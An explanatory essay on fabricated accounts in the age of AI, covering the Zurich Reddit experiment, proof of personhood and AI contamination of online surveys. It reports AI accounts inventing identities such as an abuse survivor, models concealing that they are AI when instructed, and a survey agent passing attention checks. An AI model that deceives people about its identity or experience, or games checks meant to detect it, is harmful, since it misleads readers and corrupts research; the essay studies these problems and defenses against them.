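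The draft could also be hard on the person with the genuine voicemail. According to the committee's note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough to prove authenticity once the inquiry begins, because the witness may sincerely think a deepfake is real. That makes sense for a friend who recognizes a voice, but much less for a woman who says she recorded her own phone call with the man. She could be lying, but she is unlikely to be mistaken, and the jury can judge her honesty as it would any other witness's.

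### How sure is sure enough?

The reasoning that favored acting on a stranger's report of a gas leak, but not publishing an accused manager's name, can be written as a formula. If someone can only accept or refuse, accepting does less expected harm when the probability that the account is true is above this threshold:

threshold = harm of accepting a false account ÷ (harm of accepting a false account + harm of rejecting a true one)

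Suppose a woman asks a shelter for a bed, says that her former partner has threatened to kill her, and plays a voicemail. Turning her away if she is telling the truth could get her killed, which is far worse than wasting a night's lodging on an impostor. If it is 19 times as bad, the shelter should take her in whenever the chance that she is telling the truth is above 5%. A newspaper should require stronger evidence before naming the man, because a false accusation could ruin him and the paper can usually wait to learn more. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

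| Decision | Harm of accepting a false account | Harm of rejecting a true one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a bed for the night | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Find for her in a civil lawsuit | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Publish the man's name | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Convict him of a crime | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The harms are illustrative, and people will disagree about them, especially for publication. But their order is hard to dispute, and it shows why easy fabrication should affect some decisions more than others. If the voicemail and her account together were 85% credible before voice cloning became easy and are 70% credible now, the newspaper should not name the man, but the shelter should still take her in without hesitation. If the shelter began requiring authenticated recordings, it would be applying a standard of proof suited to a court.

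Conviction also depends on the whole case, so a court can admit a recording that is far less than 91% certain to be genuine. Dashti stresses that doubt about one video is not the same as reasonable doubt about guilt. A voicemail that is 60% likely to be genuine may still help to convict a man if phone records, a neighbor's testimony and his own messages also support the case against him. If the voicemail is the only evidence, the jury should acquit him.

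Besides naming him or ignoring her, the newspaper can keep investigating or publish the story without his name. These last two options do little harm if she is lying, so they require much less confidence in her account than naming him does.

The shelter's threshold can change too. While it has empty beds, admitting an impostor does little harm. If so many people send invented stories that the beds fill up, each impostor may keep out a woman in real danger. The shelter then has to compare applicants and check what it can, even though no single applicant poses a greater risk than before to the man she accuses.

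## How should platforms treat claims of lived experience?

Unlike a shelter worker, who can talk to the woman asking for a bed, members of an online forum usually know a poster only by a username, which a fraudster or a program could be using. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts with invented life stories on a busy Reddit forum, and its moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

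### The Zurich experiment

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million members. One member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers' anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes randomly assigning posts to three kinds of AI-written reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

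For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. The accounts usually waited about 15 minutes before posting so the replies wouldn't seem too fast. The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
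|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing at the poster's identity made almost no difference. All three kinds of AI reply did better than human members, but by how much is uncertain, because the team dropped more than half of its posts and posters who deleted theirs may have been harder to persuade. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that the accounts won 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, which is under 8%. The comment total may include follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the table. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticizes the team for not controlling for bots and trolls among the people it was trying to persuade.

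The accounts often claimed to have lived through what they were discussing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a male victim of statutory rape at 15. Another criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers did not mention these identities in their write-up, but they reported that no forum member suggested AI had written the comments.

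### What people objected to

None of the forum's members had agreed to take part in the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers as saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that researchers must inform participants about risks, even low ones.

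The team's prompt for profiling members also falsely stated that those members had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. According to Pursuit, the team introduced personalized replies without seeking approval for the change. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

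Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The harm to trust outlasts the experiment, because a man who really was abused at 15 now has to tell his story to readers who know that a bot told a similar one.

### How often the bots claimed experience

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using a language model to code each one. In 42.9% of the comments, the bot claimed an identity, such as a nationality, a profession or being a survivor. In 64.7%, it appealed to first-person experience, which doesn't always require claiming an identity. Only 3.9% mentioned formal training or expertise.

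A reader can at least ask a self-described lawyer where they trained. One bot wrote that it had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts, and a claim like that is much harder to test. The bots did make some checkable claims, since 74.8% of the comments referred to outside sources such as laws or research.

Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the model's identity codings and found no systematic errors. They also report that the bots appealed to authority far more often than people did in earlier studies of the forum, though they did not compare the bots with people in the same discussions.

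### Did the invented lives change anyone's mind?

We can't tell from the experiment what effect the invented experiences had, because the researchers never compared replies that claimed an experience with otherwise similar replies that didn't. The archive doesn't help either, because it doesn't record which of the three methods produced each comment. The bots also had other advantages over ordinary members, including sixteen drafts for every reply. To isolate the effect of an invented experience, a researcher would have to show the same argument with and without it to people who had agreed to take part.

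Separate research suggests that stories help somewhat. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate how story-like 963,253 comments were. All were posted on the same forum between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots could have written them. Comments that contained a story had 1.86 times the odds of winning a delta, after allowing for length and differences between members. If that ratio applied to the 3% success rate of human members in the Zurich study, stories would raise it to only about 5%, far below the bots' 17%.

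Even that may be an overstatement, because the finding is a correlation and two earlier analyses of the forum found weaker links between stories and persuasion. The software also rates only whether a comment is told as a story, not whether the story is true or the writer's own.

Labeling a text as AI-written may not solve the problem, because the label can make readers more receptive to its argument. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view, and some were told that AI had written it. Those readers were more receptive because they thought of AI as well informed and less intent on persuading them. In a related study, readers who didn't know who had written the messages credited the human-written ones with personal experience and the AI-written ones with logic and facts.

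These experiments tested policy arguments, not personal stories. An AI label would probably damage a story's credibility more than an argument's. Readers can assess the claim that paying physics teachers extra breeds resentment without knowing who wrote it, but "my colleagues stopped speaking to me when I got the bonus" is evidence only if the teacher exists. A real teacher might have used AI to write that sentence, though, and the label would then discredit a true account.

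### What each safeguard can establish

Forum operators can ask whether a person made a post, whether the experience it claims is that person's own, and whether the events happened. Most safeguards address only the first question.

| Safeguard | Did a person make it? | Is it their own account? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on undisclosed AI | Only if members obey or moderators can tell | No | No |
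| Label for automated accounts | Only if the operator registers the account | No | No |
| Account history | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, mainly from contradictions | Very weak evidence |
| Limits on new accounts | No, but many accounts cost more | No | No |
| Human moderators | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Proof of personhood | Shows a person behind the account, not who wrote the text | No | No |

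r/ChangeMyView had a ban, and it did not stop the Zurich team. Reddit as a whole allows members to write posts with AI, though moderators can set stricter rules for their own forums, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. A ban does give moderators grounds to remove an account once they discover the deception. It would be fairer to ban invented experience and allow help with wording, so that a member who writes in her second language can still use a chatbot.

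Since March 2026, Reddit has put an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts. The label identifies bots that post sports scores, for example, but a deceptive operator won't register. Asking a suspicious account whether it is a bot is also unreliable. In *REALITYTEST* (2026), 17 text models admitted to being AI in 8% to 92% of cases when people asked directly. A single instruction to conceal it lowered the rate to below 30% for even the best models.

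Account history is cheap to buy. In November 2026, Novaknown found a Reddit account registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents and comments from aged accounts for 20 cents each. Companies have a reason to buy them. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands planting stealth marketing on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. The Zurich accounts instead earned their reputation, collecting more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's reputation score, from other members' votes. A long history can still expose an account that claims to be a nurse in one discussion and a plumber in another, but it also helps strangers profile honest members, as the Zurich team did.

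Many sites limit new accounts by requiring a phone number. Researchers who tracked the trade in throwaway numbers found that getting past this check typically costs less than 30 cents, The Jerusalem Post reports. A waiting period before the first post slows a flood of new accounts, but it is harder on someone who has just left a violent partner than on a spammer, who can prepare accounts months ahead.

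Moderators can ask a follow-up question or notice that six new members tell the same story, which automatic checks can't do. They also know what members of their forum normally talk about. But they are mostly volunteers, and they saw nothing wrong with the Zurich accounts for four months. On most claims about private life, they have no more evidence to check than any other reader.

### Proving that someone is a person without naming them

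*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real, distinct human without necessarily naming them. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. A person proves to an issuer that she is human and has not enrolled before, for example by letting a device scan her iris and compare the result with earlier scans.
2. Her phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds a matching public entry to a list of verified people.
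3. When a forum asks for proof, her phone shows mathematically that she holds the key to one of the entries, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The proof includes a code computed from her key and the forum's name. She always gets the same code on that forum, so it can refuse her a second account. Her codes on other forums are different, so the forums can't use them to match her accounts.

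The best-known system is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan at a device called an Orb, and that each business chooses which of these to require. In April, Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, DocuSign was testing World ID for signatures, and Zoom planned to use it on video calls. About 17.9 million people had signed up worldwide, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. A forum that required it would therefore exclude most people.

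Reddit asks for proof that a user is human only when an account seems suspicious. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys, which let people sign in by unlocking their own device, and was considering World ID. In an announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit concedes that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". A passkey doesn't rule out one person running many accounts.

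Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check, since a researcher was behind each one. A credential limited to one per person would have been a bigger obstacle, because the team would have needed credentials from 33 people to run 33 accounts. Each of those people could still have posted a false childhood story written by a chatbot.

The limit also depends on honest enrollment and on people keeping their credentials to themselves. DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game World's scanning stations. If credentials are cheap to rent, one fraudster can pose as many people on a forum. Users must also trust the issuer not to misuse their scans or enroll invented people.

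The benefit can still be large. Suppose the support forum that received 100 true stories of abuse and 50 invented ones in a year got all the invented ones from five people. If it accepted one story per verified person, only 5 invented stories would remain, and the share of true stories would rise from 67% to 95%. If 20 of the truthful writers then refused to have their eyes scanned, the share would fall only to 94%, so readers would have no sign that 20 people had been shut out.

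### Forums where people come for support

Pseudonyms let people describe abuse, addiction or illness without an employer or partner finding out, and some people keep a separate account for this purpose. If Reddit used one personhood code per user across its whole site, it could tell that a woman's account on a domestic violence forum and her everyday account belong to the same person, and a leak could expose her. A separate code for each forum would avoid this and still stop one person from posing as ten survivors in the same forum. Verification should still be optional here, because a requirement that burdens honest speakers more than dishonest ones can drive away the honest ones.

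A false accusation of being a bot can do more damage on such a forum than a bot's plea for comfort. Someone who has told nobody else about an assault may take the accusation as proof that nobody will believe her, and she can't easily disprove it without giving up her anonymity. Even a polite question can hurt. When *REALITYTEST* asked people how they would find out whether a match on a dating site was an AI, fewer chose to ask directly than in other situations, probably because a real person might take offense.

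How much a platform should doubt a claim depends on what the writer wants. Offering sympathy requires even less certainty than offering a bed in a shelter, because if the writer is a bot, the people who replied have lost only a few minutes. Advice deserves more caution. "I stopped taking the tablets and felt fine" could harm a reader who believes it, even if a real person wrote it, so the platform should treat it as a medical claim rather than a personal story. Requests for money and accusations against named people also need evidence beyond the writer's word.

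Forums can forbid members to call each other bots in public and have them report suspicions privately. Moderators can look for conduct that is harmful no matter who wrote the post, such as fundraising links, identical stories from several accounts or attempts to move vulnerable members into private chats. They shouldn't remove a story just because its prose is fluent or an AI detector flagged it. If they remove one by mistake, the writer should be able to appeal without giving a name.

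## Are online survey answers still evidence about people?

A researcher who runs an online survey usually knows no more about her respondents than forum members know about each other, and she pays them to answer. Most of their self-reports concern opinions, habits and feelings that she can't check individually. She can tolerate a few careless answers if they are fairly random. Answers from an AI system may be numerous and follow a pattern, but how much damage they do depends on how the system came to answer the survey.

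Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that much of the debate mixes up three things. The first is *LLM-assisted responding*, in which a person takes the survey but has a chatbot produce some or all of the answers, usually the written ones. The second is a *survey agent*, which completes the whole questionnaire by itself, in the simplest case after somebody gives it a link. The third is keeping agents undetected inside a managed panel, which is much harder. A panel is a pool of people whom a company has signed up to take surveys, and a good company checks its members' identities and devices and compares their behavior across many surveys. Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares sending an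 agent to your own survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting one into a survey on a platform to robbing a bank vault.

Suppose a survey asks people how lonely they are. A woman who has a chatbot correct her grammar has still reported her own loneliness, but a man who asks the chatbot what to write has not, and no identity check would catch him because he is a real person. Identity checks are a good defense against AI agents, which add respondents who don't exist. Either problem could be common on survey panels while the other is rare.

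### Westwood's survey agent

The alarm about survey agents comes largely from one experiment. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a general instruction of about 500 words. For each test he ran it 300 times, each time as a different invented person whose age, race, education, income, home state and party came from weighted random draws. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. One invented 88-year-old reported three children but no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. The average rent these invented people reported rose from $591 a month in the lowest income group to $2,154 in the highest.

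Survey researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain option, to catch careless people and simple programs. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon. It was less convincing on other questions, naming 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high, and never agreeing with two statements on a scale that measures a desire for chaos. Completing a survey with the agent cost about five cents, while respondents are typically paid $1.50.

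The 99.8% figure shows that the agent's answers look human, but not that a survey company would have admitted the agent. To save time, Westwood generated the answers directly, without the part of the program that operates a web page, and demonstrated the full process separately. He acknowledges that a fraudster would also need accounts on a panel, and that the panel would have to select those accounts. Rothschild and colleagues make this their main objection, pointing out that an agent on a panel would have to build a credible history and take part repeatedly without anyone noticing. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, but he published the code for his analyses and held back only the scripts that submit answers, which seems a sensible precaution.

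### How few false answers can change a result

If some of the answers to a survey come from AI, the overall result is a weighted average of two groups:

observed = (1 − ε) × human + ε × AI

Here ε (epsilon) is the share of answers that come from AI, and "human" and "AI" are the results for each group alone. Suppose 49% of the real respondents support a new tax, and AI agents make up 2% of the sample and all say yes. Observed support is then 0.98 × 49% + 0.02 × 100%, or 50.02%, which turns a minority into a bare majority.

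Westwood made a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding just 10 to 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, because the leads were small. A lead of 10 people among 1,599 is about 0.6 points, and a poll of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so careful readers would have called the race a tie anyway. Pushing the false lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false answers.

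Polling averages are a more worrying target than single polls because people trust them more. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each. Fewer than 30 false answers in each of five of those polls were enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

AI answers shift the result by ε × (AI − human), so they do little harm when they resemble human ones. If only 60% of the agents had supported the tax, the total would have moved from 49% to 49.2%. A researcher who knows ε but not what the agents answered can still set limits on real support. If she observes 50% support and knows that 2% of the answers came from agents, real support must lie between 49.0% and 51.0%. Surveying more people won't narrow that range if the share of agents stays the same.

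In an experiment, AI answers can shrink an effect or exaggerate it. If 10% of a sample were AI answers that showed no effect, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations would shrink to 0.36. Westwood's agent tended to exaggerate. He gave it a published experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike, and in more than 84% of trials it guessed that the researchers expected less support for striking a democracy. Its answers fitted that guess, with 57% support for striking a non-democracy and 23% for striking a democracy. In an earlier study with human participants, the figures were 50% and 41%. If agents made up 5% of such a sample, the gap would grow from 9 points to just over 10, and few researchers would question a result slightly stronger than they had expected.

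A British case involved far more false answers, though much cruder ones. In October 2023 the government held a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, to bots. All but two of these answered only three multiple-choice questions, and more than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted them, support for restrictions could not have exceeded about 24%. It excluded the suspect responses and went ahead with its ban. Two researchers who studied the case could not verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but answering three multiple-choice questions doesn't require a language model. If the sender had used one to vary the answers, the department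 would have had much more trouble finding them.

Anyone could respond to that consultation, and academic surveys with a public link have the same weakness. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

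### How common are AI answers on survey platforms?

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents recruited through commercial platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Even those may not have come from language models. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

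Prolific, which recruits participants for researchers, funded the study and built its detector. Gordon and one of his co-authors work there. In a pilot test, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. The test covered only five kinds of agent, so it doesn't show how many agents of other kinds the detector would miss. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector. The team also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its figures don't describe the platforms' lower-rated members.

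Westwood and Samuel Frederick reached a more worrying conclusion. They audited one platform using typing speed and pasted text, and projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points (reported in Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). By the mixture formula, AI answers would have to differ from human ones by about 52 points to cause that shift. Some questions might produce such a gap, but most probably would not.

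Rothschild and colleagues think the audit's rate is too high because Westwood and Frederick apparently did not apply routine screening before they counted. They add that nobody can check the result without the questionnaire, sampling plan and analysis, which the two did not publish. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the audit, rejected this critique in May 2026. The critics are not neutral either, since Gordon is one of them and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. But their complaint about missing details is fair, and it resembles Westwood's complaint about Prolific's detector.

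University researchers with no stated tie to a platform have since published two larger bodies of evidence. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 candidate tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and all of the commercial agents that had only simple instructions. The team then gave the tests to respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's share was not significantly different from that of the in-person group. People who pasted text or looked up an answer could fail too, so these figures may include people as well as agents.

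Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use directly. They asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study to share their Prolific records as well, then matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions by 408 people between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had answered a question or materially contributed to an answer in 7,100 of them, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise over the period. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers running the studies approved 99.6% of all assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They paid for all 60 that Sehgal's team could confirm had broken an explicit ban on AI.

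The 1% figure could be too low. About three quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose records the team did not have, and 342 of the 767 people who had donated chat histories did not share their Prolific records. The figure could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Still, the true figure would be close to the largest estimates only if a great deal of use were hidden.

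### Why estimates run from under 1% to over 80%

The highest estimate of LLM use comes from a small experiment in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They counted people as LLM users if their copying and pasting suggested it or if they admitted it. By this measure, 83.7% of the MTurk participants used an LLM, compared with 8% on Prolific. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their participants reported having used an LLM to answer open-ended questions.

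| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that looked like an agent's | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use an LLM in one survey | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had ever used an LLM for written answers | 34% | – |
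| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it in a study | 68% | – |

The two figures from Sehgal and colleagues describe the same 408 people. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in 500 surveys counts fully toward the 68% of people but adds almost nothing to the 1% of submissions. A researcher deciding whether to trust her data needs the share of submissions, but headlines about how many people "use AI in surveys" often give the share of people.

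Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, of the roughly 800 participants behind the 34% figure, about a quarter sometimes used AI for help with writing and fewer than 10% used it very often. The most common reason people gave for using it was difficulty expressing their thoughts. Many of them may therefore have been like the woman who wanted her grammar corrected.

Estimates of AI use depend at least as much on the platform as on the definition. On MTurk, 40.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together, and people who click at random may also have said they used AI. The 83.7% may therefore reflect organized fraud as much as ordinary chatbot use. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026, so the worst figures come from a platform in decline. On a well-run panel, probably a few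 percent of responses at most involve AI help, and fewer come from agents. Both rates are likely higher when a survey asks for a lot of writing.

### How AI answers differ from human ones

Xu and Malkin asked their participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using an LLM, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist, and the rest mostly chose friends, relatives or performers.

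Another question was about how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected LLM answers typically covered four themes instead of one and were more than twice as long as the other answers, but they were also more similar to each other. Only 11.1% included a request to delete the data, compared with 29.6% of the other answers. A researcher who read one suspected answer might think it unusually thorough, because the repetition is noticeable only across many answers.

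These differences partly reflect differences between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected chatbot users came from MTurk. Suspected users also did worse on a simple comprehension question, which 67.4% of them answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants, although the leading chatbots got it right. Some people probably had a chatbot write their answers and clicked carelessly through the rest of the survey.

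Homogeneous AI answers can distort survey results even when they leave the average unchanged. Suppose half of a sample rates a policy 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, so the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. If AI answers of 5 replace a fifth of the ratings, drawn equally from both halves, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation falls to about 2.7, and a divided public looks more moderate than it is. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that AI answers also tend to reflect Western norms, which could hide differences between cultures.

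A survey answer can still be true if a chatbot influenced it. Whether that influence counts as contamination depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when researchers should accept AI help as part of how people now respond. If a voter asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure and votes accordingly, a poll should record the opinion he ends up with. But if researchers are testing his memory, they should not credit him with information the chatbot supplied.

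### Fraud by people

Litman and several other researchers think that people who lie for money are still a bigger problem than AI. His team studied MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers. Many researchers had taken such accounts for bots, but when the team showed their owners pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian name. The team also invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, some of whom spoke little English. It found social networks where members traded advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. Speaking Indian English is of course no sign of dishonesty. The fraud lies in claiming to live somewhere else to qualify for a survey. (Interviewers meet imposter participants of this kind too.)

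The mixture formula also applies to these people, and it shows why they distort estimates of rare behavior most. In 2020 a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but later attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data. Suppose that nobody drinks bleach but 4% of respondents say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for more surveys. The survey would then show 4% of people drinking bleach, or about ten million American adults. The same 4% would shift the result by only two points on a question that divides the public evenly.

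Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit these groups. In an earlier Pew test of opt-in surveys, which anyone can join, average errors for young and Hispanic adults were nearly twice as large as those for the whole population.

Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of human answers varied greatly between types of platform, and that this mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help. Companies that manage their own panels did better than marketplaces that pass along respondents from many suppliers. Prolific's chief executive puts the cost of a high-quality respondent at $8.26 on a managed panel and $74.43 on a marketplace (Bradley, 2026, *The AI agent debate in online research*). Prolific manages its own panel and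 Litman's company also sells access to respondents, so both have reason to blame cheap competitors, but that motive does not easily explain the video interviews.

The two problems are also likely to merge. Litman's team could recognize many of the fraudulent accounts by their vocabulary or poor English, and a chatbot removes both clues. Someone who speaks no English can now pose as a nurse in Ohio and answer open-ended questions fluently. A careful researcher might then classify him as a human respondent who used AI, although nothing he reported was true.

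### Which countermeasures work?

Records of typing were the best single test in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. Six experts who did not know the tests built agents, and the full set of tests caught those too. A seventh expert, who knew every test and could practice on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Such an agent would lose money for someone who wants the payment, but it might make sense for someone who wants to influence an election poll.

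Agents are also getting cheaper to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which cost only electricity to run once the computer was set up. Every agent failed at least one check, but they failed different ones, so researchers need several. Zhang and colleagues also advise varying the checks so that fraudsters can't prepare for them. Recording how people type raises privacy concerns, and researchers should tell participants about it.

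Software that examines only the text is less reliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. A method that combined several behavioral clues beat the best detector by 0.14, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Rilla and colleagues, however, found that written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The findings are compatible because Rilla's team compared group averages, and a clear difference between groups may still be too small to identify one respondent.

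As with the insurer's photo detector, false alarms matter most where fakes are rare. If only 1% of respondents are agents, most of those who fail Zhang's five tests will be honest people. The researcher can reasonably leave everyone who fails out of her analysis, but she shouldn't refuse to pay them.

Researchers can easily ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the number of suspected LLM users fell from four (8%) to zero, though this could be due to chance. The request had a clearer effect on some commercial agents. Anthropic's Claude completed most runs of the ordinary survey but refused all 30 runs of the version with the request, while Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30. Google's Gemini refused every version. Sehgal found that people who ignored a ban still got paid, which suggests that instructions alone won't deter anyone determined to cheat.

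Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of MTurk participants still used an LLM when copy and paste was blocked, down from 83.7%. But 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, so some people who could no longer paste evidently put in no more effort than before. Xu and Malkin suspect that blocking would work better on a platform with more conscientious participants, but they recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

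Removing more people doesn't necessarily improve a survey. Pew Research Center tried three ways of screening 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Trap questions excluded 18% of them, an automated screening service excluded 48%, and matching people to a list of registered voters excluded 64%. Trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of answering yes to everything. Matching made that habit more common and did not reduce error, possibly because a match shows only that a voter with those details exists, not that the voter is the one answering. Trap questions help catch careless people, but Westwood's agent would have passed most of them.

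Verified panels screen accounts instead of individual answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with few failures had enrollment procedures that seemed to rule out launching many agents at once. Identity checks don't stop a verified member from asking a chatbot for help, but a panel can track its members over time. Excluding the 21 heaviest users from Sehgal's data would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. Such users are hard to identify in advance, since researchers approve nearly all of their work. Prolific's optional detector for AI help covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

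Probability samples offer the strongest protection against large-scale fraud. The polling organization selects people at random, for example from a list of addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Members of Pew Research Center's panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a fraudster could earn little. This argument rests on incentives, not a measured effect, and a member could still ask a chatbot what to write. Recruiting this way is also slow and expensive, so small research projects will often have to use a good opt-in panel instead.

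| Measure | Against chatbot help | Against agents | Against lying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and pasting records | Good when people paste | Good, but needs updating | Weak |
| Request not to use AI | Uncertain | Stops some commercial agents | None |
| Blocked pasting | Some, but answers may get worse | Stops some agents | None |
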